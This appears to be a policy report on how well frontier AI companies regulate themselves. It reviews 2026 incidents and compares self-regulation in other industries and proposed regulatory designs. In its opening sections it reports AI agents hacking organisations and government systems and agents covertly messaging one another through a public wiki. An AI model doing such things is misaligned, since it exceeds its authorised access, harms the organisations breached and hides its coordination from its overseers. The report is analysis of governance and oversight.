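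Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company's response to the breach "was not good enough" and that it had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact. Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties even when it had only partial information. It had reported a more recent hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

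OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but waited about a month to inform Services Australia. Hugging Face was already investigating and had gone public, while Services Australia knew nothing. These two cases are only weak evidence that companies hurry only when they can no longer hide a problem, and Anthropic is a counterexample. It sent its notices within three days, although the organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

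### Incidents that outsiders disclosed

Outsiders revealed two other cases. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had been using a largely dormant German wiki to leave messages for one another. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over roughly two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared and did not say when it had learned of it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet.

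OpenAI argued that the industry has no clear standard for disclosing this kind of behavior. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* counters that the company had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but acknowledges that a wiki full of messages from agents doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The disclosure came at least 110 days after the hacking.

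Two days before Google's disclosure, OpenAI announced six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025, and set deadlines for future disclosures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, so the public may wait longest to hear about a breach like the one in Australia, although Kwon's later promise should mean that the victim hears sooner. OpenAI wants to work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria, but for now it decides which category each incident falls into.

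By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

### Pauses and a withheld model

Defenders of self-regulation can answer that the public knows most of this because the companies published it. Both companies also gave up things of commercial value. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and some training, and OpenAI shut down a research model. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next model, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

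On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

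These decisions count against the two-developer game, which predicts that neither company will hold back. But by the autumn the FTC was investigating both companies, and several states had sued OpenAI. The pauses may therefore show that the threat of law works, as Swire would expect, and not that companies restrain themselves without it. Anthropic could also afford a delay better than most companies, because it had raised $81 billion in a record share offering. Its shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement. It set the new standard itself and will judge when it has met it. But Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block training.

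Critics put more weight on what happened before the pauses. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns for years, including with executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of the Reuters story. The concerns included overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and regularly checks its internal tools. One source said that in August OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to work on security infrastructure.

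If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's board had heard about weaknesses long before the company made a large effort to fix them. That is a bad sign for the September accord, which makes a board committee the last check on a company's controls. Many security experts also think basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes included insufficient security controls and models that had improved faster than expected.

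### What an outsider could have compelled

Critics and defenders can agree on these dates but disagree about whether it matters that the companies acted by choice. After the Hugging Face breach, Casar and another Democratic congressman, Pat Ryan, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer. OpenAI could publish a 37-page account of one incident without telling them whether there were others. It did send a report on the wiki to the European Commission, which enforces a legal duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

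A defender of self-regulation can reply that legal powers would have achieved little if nobody knew about the breach. Kwon agreed at the Sydney hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. A duty to report would have shortened the 29-day delay after OpenAI discovered the breach, but not the weeks before the discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome such a duty.

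To shorten the earlier delay, the law would have to make companies search their records. Anthropic's first review shows that such a search can be quick. OpenAI's is far larger, and the company is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models examine about 50 petabytes of data. A company that searches voluntarily also decides how far back to look. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, although one of the incidents it had already disclosed happened that October.

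The number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of safety, because a company that searches harder will find more. A company that has disclosed none may have had none, or may not have looked for them. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusions into the country's government systems.

Outsiders can sometimes find traces of what agents did, as the Nightingale researchers did because the agents had written on a public website. In late September Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents in the same period, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. OpenAI owns the records that might settle the question, and Transluce can't inspect them without the company's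 permission.

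## How has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Both sides of the AI debate cite other industries that have had to control dangers outsiders could barely see. Defenders of self-regulation point to nuclear power and stockbroking, and critics point to chemicals and online privacy. The table compares all four on the same questions, along with aviation, where the government wrote the rules but a company did much of the checking.

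| Industry | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | Sanction | Public authority behind it | What people measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Trade association | Each company, until the 2000s | Expulsion, which the association did not use in the first decade | Pollution law, but no agency enforced the industry's codes | Toxic emissions, accidents |
| Nuclear power | Industry institute | Teams that include staff from other utilities | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | An agency that can shut a plant | Unplanned shutdowns |
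| Securities | Industry body, with a federal agency's approval | The body's own examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | An agency that can overrule the body | Share prices, frauds |
| Aviation | Federal agency | The manufacturer's employees, acting for the agency | Refusal or loss of certification | The same agency | Crashes |
| Online privacy | Companies and their associations | Certification firms, or nobody | Loss of a seal or membership | An agency that can punish deception | Share of websites following basic privacy principles |

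### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive.

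King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies. US law makes factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave them data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate for a typical plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

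Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that relied on companies joining or leaving the programme, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies did either. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme made its members worse, but are more confident that it did not make them better. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen impressive progress and might have credited the programme.

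Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in unrecorded ways. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using the circumstances of a company's other plants. If political pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads a company to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, even though nothing there has changed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis, so the size of the effect depends on the method. Neither version found that membership reduced plants' pollution on average.

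The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The results may differ from those for pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and attracts wide attention, while a slow leak mostly harms the neighbours. Self-regulation may have worked where the company's interest already overlapped with the public's.

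In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents from the change. This doesn't prove that certification achieved nothing, but it is a reason not to assume that hiring the auditors in the 2026 accord will by itself make AI safer.

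The programme gave member companies some protection for their reputations, whether or not they polluted less. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory institution.

### Nuclear power

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, America's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch the operators at work and grade the plant. INPO has presented these grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account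 when it sets premiums, so a plant with a poor grade pays more.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs INPO's self-regulation with legal authority. The *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) between the two provides for sharing information but does not change the NRC's statutory duties. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They quote Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book did much to establish INPO's reputation as a success, describing the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

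Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. It is unclear how much credit INPO deserves for this. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries. The most admired example of self-regulation has therefore been tested less rigorously than the chemical programme, which looks bad partly because its results could be checked.

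INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly but means the public has to trust the results without seeing them. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition worried about a reactor in New York State, complained to a senator that the NRC had transferred some monitoring to INPO, which did not have to share its findings. Two congressmen also asked the government's auditors to examine the NRC's relationship with INPO. According to GAO (1991), the congressmen thought INPO's evaluations could usefully supplement the NRC's work.

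After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, a national commission suggested that oil companies consider a body like INPO. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, the commission suggested it "as a supplement to government oversight".

### Securities

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let America's stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ready to step in. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as quoted by the Cato Institute. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges and led to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

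In 1975, after seeing gaps in the securities industry's policing of itself, Congress made more of the private bodies' rules and penalties subject to the SEC's approval or review. It also gave the agency more power to change those rules and to enforce the law directly.

Another gap in self-regulation became public in 1994. Dealers on the Nasdaq market, which the NASD both owned and policed, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found from published quotes that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the difference between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 instead of $125. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules.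 Thomas notes that the agency then required a more diverse governing board, with seats for the public.

In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade securities for the public, and more than 3,000 do. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or end its business, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to Thomas, the SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Members' fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

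These powers did not stop Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq whose brokerage was a FINRA member. In December 2008 he admitted to running an enormous fraud that paid old investors with new investors' money. FINRA set up a whistleblower office in response. But the SEC had also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings for years and investigating him, so his case counts against public regulators as much as private ones.

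The government has continued to tighten its control. A federal appeals court recently thought FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Cato Institute calls the long-term trend the "federalization" of self-regulation and considers some of it justified. Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly concluded that the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. The SEC has an interest in that conclusion, since it would have to do FINRA's work if FINRA did not exist. But the history is fairly good evidence that an industry body can do most of the daily work of regulation when membership is compulsory and an agency can overrule it.

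### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety rules for American aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new design. Accident rates fell for decades while the agency delegated some of this work, so delegation is not reckless in itself.

Boeing's 737 MAX exposed the main weakness of self-regulation. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, the company made MCAS more powerful without making this clear to the FAA officials deciding what pilots needed to know, and those officials agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

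A committee of the House of Representatives blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and on far too little oversight by the FAA. It also described commercial pressure on Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. Telling the regulator about an unfamiliar system could therefore cost Boeing money. In Boeing's 2016 survey of employees who did checks for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

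The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the safety rules for Boeing's 737 MAX and could have refused to certify the plane. The penalties were also severe, and Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. But the FAA could not use its power in time because it relied on Boeing to tell it what the plane's flight-control software did. A government that let AI developers test their own models against a public standard would run the same risk. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over which of the manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf, and let it fine managers who interfere with them.

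### Online privacy

In the late 1990s American websites wrote their own privacy policies, and some displayed a seal from a certification firm such as TRUSTe. The FTC at first encouraged this. Its surveys found that the share of websites with any privacy disclosure rose from 14% in 1998 to 88% in 2000. But in 2000 only 8% of sites carried a seal, and only 20% even partly followed all four principles the agency considered basic: telling visitors what the site collected, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their own data, and keeping the data secure.

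The FTC concluded that self-regulation alone was not enough and voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. Congress did not pass one, and in 2001 a new chairman chose to focus on enforcing existing law. The industry's efforts then weakened, as Swire told the Senate. In 2010 the FTC's staff judged that self-regulation had been too slow and had still not adequately protected consumers.

Certifiers also needed oversight. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews its seals implied between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Companies paid TRUSTe to certify them, so it had little reason to look for faults that might lose it customers. An AI developer's external auditor will have the same conflict of interest unless someone other than the developer chooses or supervises the auditor.

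### When an industry needs standards to exist

Defenders of self-regulation have better evidence from young industries. In 1895 plumbers around Boston faced nine different standards for the size of sprinkler pipes and the spacing of sprinklers. The next year insurers and manufacturers founded the National Fire Protection Association, and many states and towns have since written its codes into law. After the US military paid for the first network, the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body open to anyone, wrote most of the internet's technical standards. When fracking, a drilling method, spread in the mid-2000s, some towns banned it, while other governments allowed it and copied many of the oil industry's standards into their rules.

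California's experience with hydrogen cars suggests what can happen without such standards. In 2005 the state announced plans for up to 250 fuelling stations. Years later it had spent $125 million and had about 50. A comprehensive national safety code for hydrogen appeared only in 2011, and California adopted it in 2014, so early builders had to work out permits case by case. The lack of standards probably slowed them, but drivers also had little reason to buy a car with nowhere to refuel. Since then the federal Department of Energy has looked for gaps in the private standards and paid for research to fill them.

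In these industries, companies often took the lead in regulating themselves, while public authorities guided the process by funding research, pointing out gaps or turning private codes into law. These efforts succeeded, but mostly at something other than restraining a dangerous product. A sprinkler has to fit the pipe and a phone has to follow the Wi-Fi standard, but a company can sell an AI model that doesn't meet a shared safety standard. Fracking is a closer comparison because its standards were meant to prevent leaks and explosions. However, the spread of those standards shows only that governments accepted them, not that they made drilling safe.

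### How each side picks its cases

Critics of self-regulation can easily find failures to cite. Aguilera's *The Perils of Self-Regulation* cites the 2008 financial crisis and says the SEC later admitted that self-regulation of investment banks had contributed to it. But under that SEC programme, large banks volunteered for supervision by the agency, so it resembled the voluntary government review in the June 2026 order more than an industry code. Defenders are also selective when they cite INPO without mentioning the government regulator behind it.

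These industries are not typical. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only where the public thought an industry was unsafe or untrustworthy. Comparing such industries with ordinary ones would make self-regulation look worse than it is, just as hospitals look dangerous if one forgets that their patients were already ill. People also remember these industries because something went wrong in them, and few would write about a trade body that had prevented every disaster from the start.

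Whether Responsible Care looks successful also depends on the measure. It fails on emissions but does well on accidents, so a partisan could truthfully report either result. King and Lenox point out that their study was possible because they examined one of the most closely measured industries in a country with strict reporting laws, and that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Most self-regulation can't be evaluated because the data don't exist.

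### What separated success from failure

Five cases can't prove a general rule, but they make some explanations more plausible than others. The conditions that often come up are a small membership, visible breaches, shared damage to reputation, a credible threat from government, and real sanctions.

A small membership helps when an industry body enforces its rules mainly through peer pressure. INPO had far fewer members than Responsible Care, which covered about 180 very different companies. FINRA can oversee thousands of members because it can expel them. Frontier AI appears to meet the size condition, since six companies signed the 2026 accord and Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. But King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition among nuclear utilities. A utility usually lost no customers by helping another run its reactor better, whereas OpenAI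 and Anthropic compete directly. Developers outside the group, including foreign ones, could also undercut its rules.

Frontier AI does worst on how easily outsiders can see breaches. Researchers could study chemical emissions because companies had to report them, and could spot price-fixing on Nasdaq from public quotes. INPO's reviewers inspect nuclear plants in person. But outsiders usually can't see which tests an AI developer skipped, and most of the evidence on the 2026 incidents was in the companies' own records.

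Shared damage to reputation gives an industry a reason to start a self-regulation scheme, but it gives each member much less reason to obey it. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry as a whole often suffers the consequences of failing to self-regulate. Bhopal badly damaged the chemical companies' shared reputation, yet Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution. AI companies' reputations are probably linked too. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked its own records within days, and the FTC is investigating several developers at once. But a trade body can also protect a shared reputation by improving the industry's image, which is cheaper than improving its conduct.

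The credible threat is present in the more successful cases, but it faded in online privacy. It is uneven for frontier AI. State laws, lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry put pressure on developers, and control of Congress is about to change. But President Trump has said he sees no need for more rules, and no federal agency has a general power to shut down a model the way the NRC can shut down a reactor.

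The accord contains no sanctions. A developer that broke it might be sued for deception, but would face no penalty comparable to a brokerage losing its right to trade.

The 737 MAX and Madoff cases suggest that threats and sanctions are not enough when the regulator doesn't know what is happening. After comparing Responsible Care with INPO, King and Lenox similarly suggested that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a public agency, an independent certifier or even the press. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also lists outside coercion and clear, impartial evaluation as marks of effective programmes. The accord's external auditors could become informed outsiders if they get enough access, but they cannot impose penalties.

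### If the first failure is the worst

All these industries improved their rules after something went wrong. The nuclear industry's warning was the accident at Three Mile Island, where luckily the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The breaches of 2026 may have been a comparable warning for AI, since they alarmed everyone but did limited damage. The six companies signed their accord about eleven weeks after agents broke into Hugging Face, faster than the utilities founded INPO. But the utilities created an institution with its own inspectors, while the companies have so far agreed only on a page of text and some deadlines.

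Reactor operators also had a long time to learn. The same designs ran for decades, and small failures such as unplanned shutdowns happened often enough to count and compare. AI developers replace their models every few months and have no agreed measure of small failures. Lessons from one model may not apply to the next, especially if the next has new capabilities.

After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the entire fleet within days. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied its weights or the developer has published them. Thomas argues that harms which cannot be undone or compensated for require tests and safeguards before release, because a court may rule too late to help. If a model helped someone make a contagious pathogen, the disease would keep spreading even if the developer quickly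 corrected its tests.

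## Could private regulators under public supervision meet the objections?

If some harms can't be undone, somebody has to test a model before release, and that tester needs both inside knowledge and the power to act on the results. Government doesn't have enough of that knowledge, and companies have little incentive to use theirs against themselves. Several proposals therefore let private specialists test models under the supervision of a public authority.

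An example helps tell these proposals apart. A developer tests a new model and finds that it gives novices more help in making a dangerous pathogen than a set threshold allows. The developer has added filters that it believes will block such requests and wants to release the model next week.

### One compulsory body

Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants Congress to require every frontier developer to join a single self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Membership would depend on a company's computing power, revenue and research spending. A new federal agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry body, as the SRO and supervise it. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Members' fees would fund the SRO, so it could pay market wages.

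The SRO's major rules would need public comment and the agency's approval, and the statute would require the agency to decide within months. Minor changes, such as an updated test, would take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them afterwards.

In the example, the developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results. If the results were inadequate, the SRO could demand better safeguards or block the release. A developer that released the model without completing the process would face fines and the model's suspension. If the SRO failed to act, the agency could go to court, provided Congress gave it that power.

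In July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body based on FINRA, the stockbrokers' SRO. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not tune a model to pass them.

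Hassabis set no date for making review mandatory. While it is voluntary, the developer in the example could skip the review, or fail it and release the model anyway. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to this gap and asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026).

Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive supported the idea, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk spoke warmly of it, and that, according to Bloomberg, the Trump administration was considering such a body under the SEC. Hassabis hoped to have it running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The accord that six companies signed in September instead left each company to hire its own auditor.

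### Regulators that compete for customers

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) sets out a different plan, a regulatory market, which she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each regulator works out its own tests and requirements. Developers choose a regulator and must stay in good standing with it, or the government penalises them.

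For biological risk, Hadfield suggests that a model should not make a non-state group more likely to be able to develop a weapon than existing tools without AI already do. In this example, the developer would take its model to a regulator of its choice, which would test the model against that limit. The government could suspend or cancel the licence of a regulator that was too lenient.

Hadfield wants private regulators to compete because the science of testing AI isn't settled yet. They could raise capital, invent better tests and profit from them. Government would only have to judge whether their methods achieved the outcome, which she expects to be easier than specifying the methods.

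She also proposes a separate national registry. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested their most advanced models and what risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. That power would matter in the example because a private regulator in the regulatory market can refuse to approve a model but has no direct way to take it off sale.

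### Protection in return for certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes an entirely optional scheme in which a government commission would license private bodies to certify developers and audit them once a year. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of a model could not bring a tort claim, such as a negligence suit, against its certified developer.

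A developer would lose this safe harbour by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball would also preserve claims under consumer-protection and civil rights statutes, and claims over a developer's own use of its models. The safe harbour therefore probably would not have protected OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners aren't liable when a customer commits fraud by phone. He argues that because intelligence has so many uses, holding developers liable for all of them would make them pay for the misdeeds of a whole civilisation. But he concedes that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas an AI developer could choose not to join his scheme.

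A developer outside the scheme could release the model in the example immediately. A certified developer that released it would risk losing its certificate, but Ball does not list a power to block the release.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 is the only one of these designs to have become law, and the final version is much weaker than earlier ones. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version with a state AI standards and safety commission. Thomas, writing in April, described liability benefits for companies that passed verification. The text the governor signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither.

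The signed law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. If a victim sues, an auditor's check of the model under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a good audit may help the developer but does not shield it. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

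SB 813 would not require the developer in the example to do anything. It may matter more later, because a legislature that wanted to make audits mandatory would already have a list of vetted auditors.

### Who could stop the release?

| Design | Who must act? | Who can stop the release? | Who pays if the released model causes harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's SRO | The developer must run further tests and submit the results | The SRO, or the agency through a court | The developer, if victims win a lawsuit; Thomas proposes no safe harbour |
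| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody at first; later the developer must submit the model | Nobody at first; later the model needs a pass for the US market | Hassabis does not say, so existing law would presumably apply |
| Hadfield's regulatory market | The developer must satisfy a licensed regulator | The regulator can refuse approval and the government can penalise; a registry could halt use | Hadfield does not say, so existing law would presumably apply |
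| Ball's opt-in certification | Only a developer that has opted in | Nobody directly; the private body can withdraw the certificate | Victims of misuse, unless the developer was at least grossly negligent or deceitful |
| SB 813 | Nobody | Nobody under this law | The developer, if victims win a lawsuit; an audit counts as evidence |

Under Ball's scheme, victims would bear the cost of a certified developer's ordinary carelessness. Releasing a model known to exceed the threshold might count as recklessness, but the developer would cite its filters in its defense. Ball offers a variant in which full protection stops at a limit such as $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, the developer would have either no protection or only a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. A biological attack could easily exceed such a limit, so who paid would depend largely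 on which version legislators chose.

Ball also notes that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, which his outline doesn't include.

A regulator can also make the mistake of blocking a safe model. The developer would then lose sales and complain loudly. The future victims of a wrongly approved model can't complain in advance, so any regulator, public or private, will hear far more complaints about being too cautious than about being too lenient.

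### A dozen powerful members

Thomas accepts that an SRO with perhaps a dozen very influential members could fall under their control. As safeguards, he wants strong independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene. He also argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that an SRO would replace this with a public process. And a few companies are easier to watch than FINRA's thousands of brokers, among whom a fraudster can hide.

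The last reply is the strongest. An SRO wouldn't stop its members from lobbying Congress or the supervising agency, so the public process would more likely add to the private one than replace it. The board could also become unwieldy. If twelve members each had a seat, independent directors would need thirteen seats for a majority. Thomas wants a balance between industry and independent directors but does not promise the independents a majority.

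FINRA's record partly supports the critics. Kahn cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply fully. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA applied its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokerages to no firms in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it is not disinterested, but it used public records that others can check.

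A captured SRO might also keep out newcomers. Thomas replies that frontier models already require billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance costs would hardly deter anyone who could afford to build one. This reply is convincing about costs but overlooks rules that some companies could not follow however much they spent. If the SRO required developers to monitor how people use their models, a company that runs its model on its own computers could comply, but one that publishes its weights usually could not, as Ball points out. Such a rule might be justified in the biological case, but it would also remove a class of competitors. Hassabis would give open-source developers a voice on the board, and Thomas relies on public comment and the agency to catch rules that unfairly exclude rivals.

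### Choosing a lenient regulator

In Hadfield's and Ball's designs, developers choose their regulator, which gives regulators a reason to be lenient. Hadfield answers that a private regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds it has failed to achieve the required outcome. She claims only that the risk of capture is probably no higher for private regulators than for public ones.

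Her answer depends on the government noticing the failure. The government could compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different regulators, but it can't wait for biological attacks to find out which regulator's tests were too easy. Officials would have to test some models themselves. Thomas objects to regulatory markets for this reason, arguing that the government would end up duplicating the private regulators' work. It would take less work to have two regulators test the same model and investigate when they disagreed.

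Ball's proposal includes collective punishment. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer the body had certified would lose its safe harbour, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

If losing the safe harbour would cost a developer $1 billion and a lenient body would save it $60 million a year, the developer would choose the lenient body unless doing so raised its yearly chance of losing protection by more than six percentage points. The government might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that covered half the industry. Thomas adds that peer pressure would not work in the small bodies the scheme would allow for specialised uses, because too few members would share the punishment.

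SB 813 lets developers choose and pay their own auditor. The fee must be at market rates and can't depend on the result, so a developer can't offer extra money for a favorable audit. But an auditor still has a reason to please the developer, because it may want to be hired again the next year. The agency could go further, because it must consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to designate or suspend an auditor. For example, it could refuse auditors who earned most of their income from one developer. The auditors' annual reports must describe their methods and changes in their funding, but not what they found at any particular company.

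Thomas's SRO would remove the developer's choice, since it would either do the audits itself or set requirements for outside auditors. The remaining danger is that this single regulator could be a bad one.

### Public power in private hands

According to the Cato Institute, the US Constitution generally bars Congress from giving private bodies coercive authority without supervision, but courts have let them help regulate if public officials supervise them and keep the final say. Thomas therefore gives his agency the last word on rules and penalties.

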